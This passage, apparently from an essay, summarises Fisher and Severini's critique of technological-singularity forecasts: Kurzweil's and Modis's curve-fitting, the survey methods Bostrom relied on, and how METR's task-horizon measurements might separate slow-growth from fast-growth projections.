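Fisher and Severini conclude that the two sides disagree mainly about the nature of history and only secondarily about technical facts. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how long a period a forecaster may use, and whether innovation overcomes obstacles faster than new ones appear. Progress accelerates if innovation is faster, grows steadily if the two keep pace, and stagnates if new obstacles appear faster. Anyone who forecasts a singularity or rules one out has to assume an answer to all three questions.

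They criticise both Kurzweil and Modis for fitting one kind of curve to very different processes. An S-curve suits the share of people who use the internet, but applying one to the whole of history assumes the limit that Modis is trying to demonstrate. They still think people who consider the singularity inevitable have more to prove, because these forecasters need a favourable answer to every question and must be certain of each one.

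Replacing charts with expert opinion does not avoid the problem. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of AI researchers to estimate when human-level machines would arrive, but many of the respondents had probably formed their views from the same charts. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of the people contacted answered, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences organised by the people who ran the surveys.

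Fisher and Severini's conclusion fits the milestone dispute very well, because no future observation will settle which events since the Big Bang belong on the list. It fits METR's measurements less well, because people with different views of history could agree on which growth rate had proved right. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, it will be about 167 hours in February 2028 at the slow rate and about 3,700 hours, almost two working years, at the fast one. Telling these apart will require METR or someone else to have built long enough tests by then.
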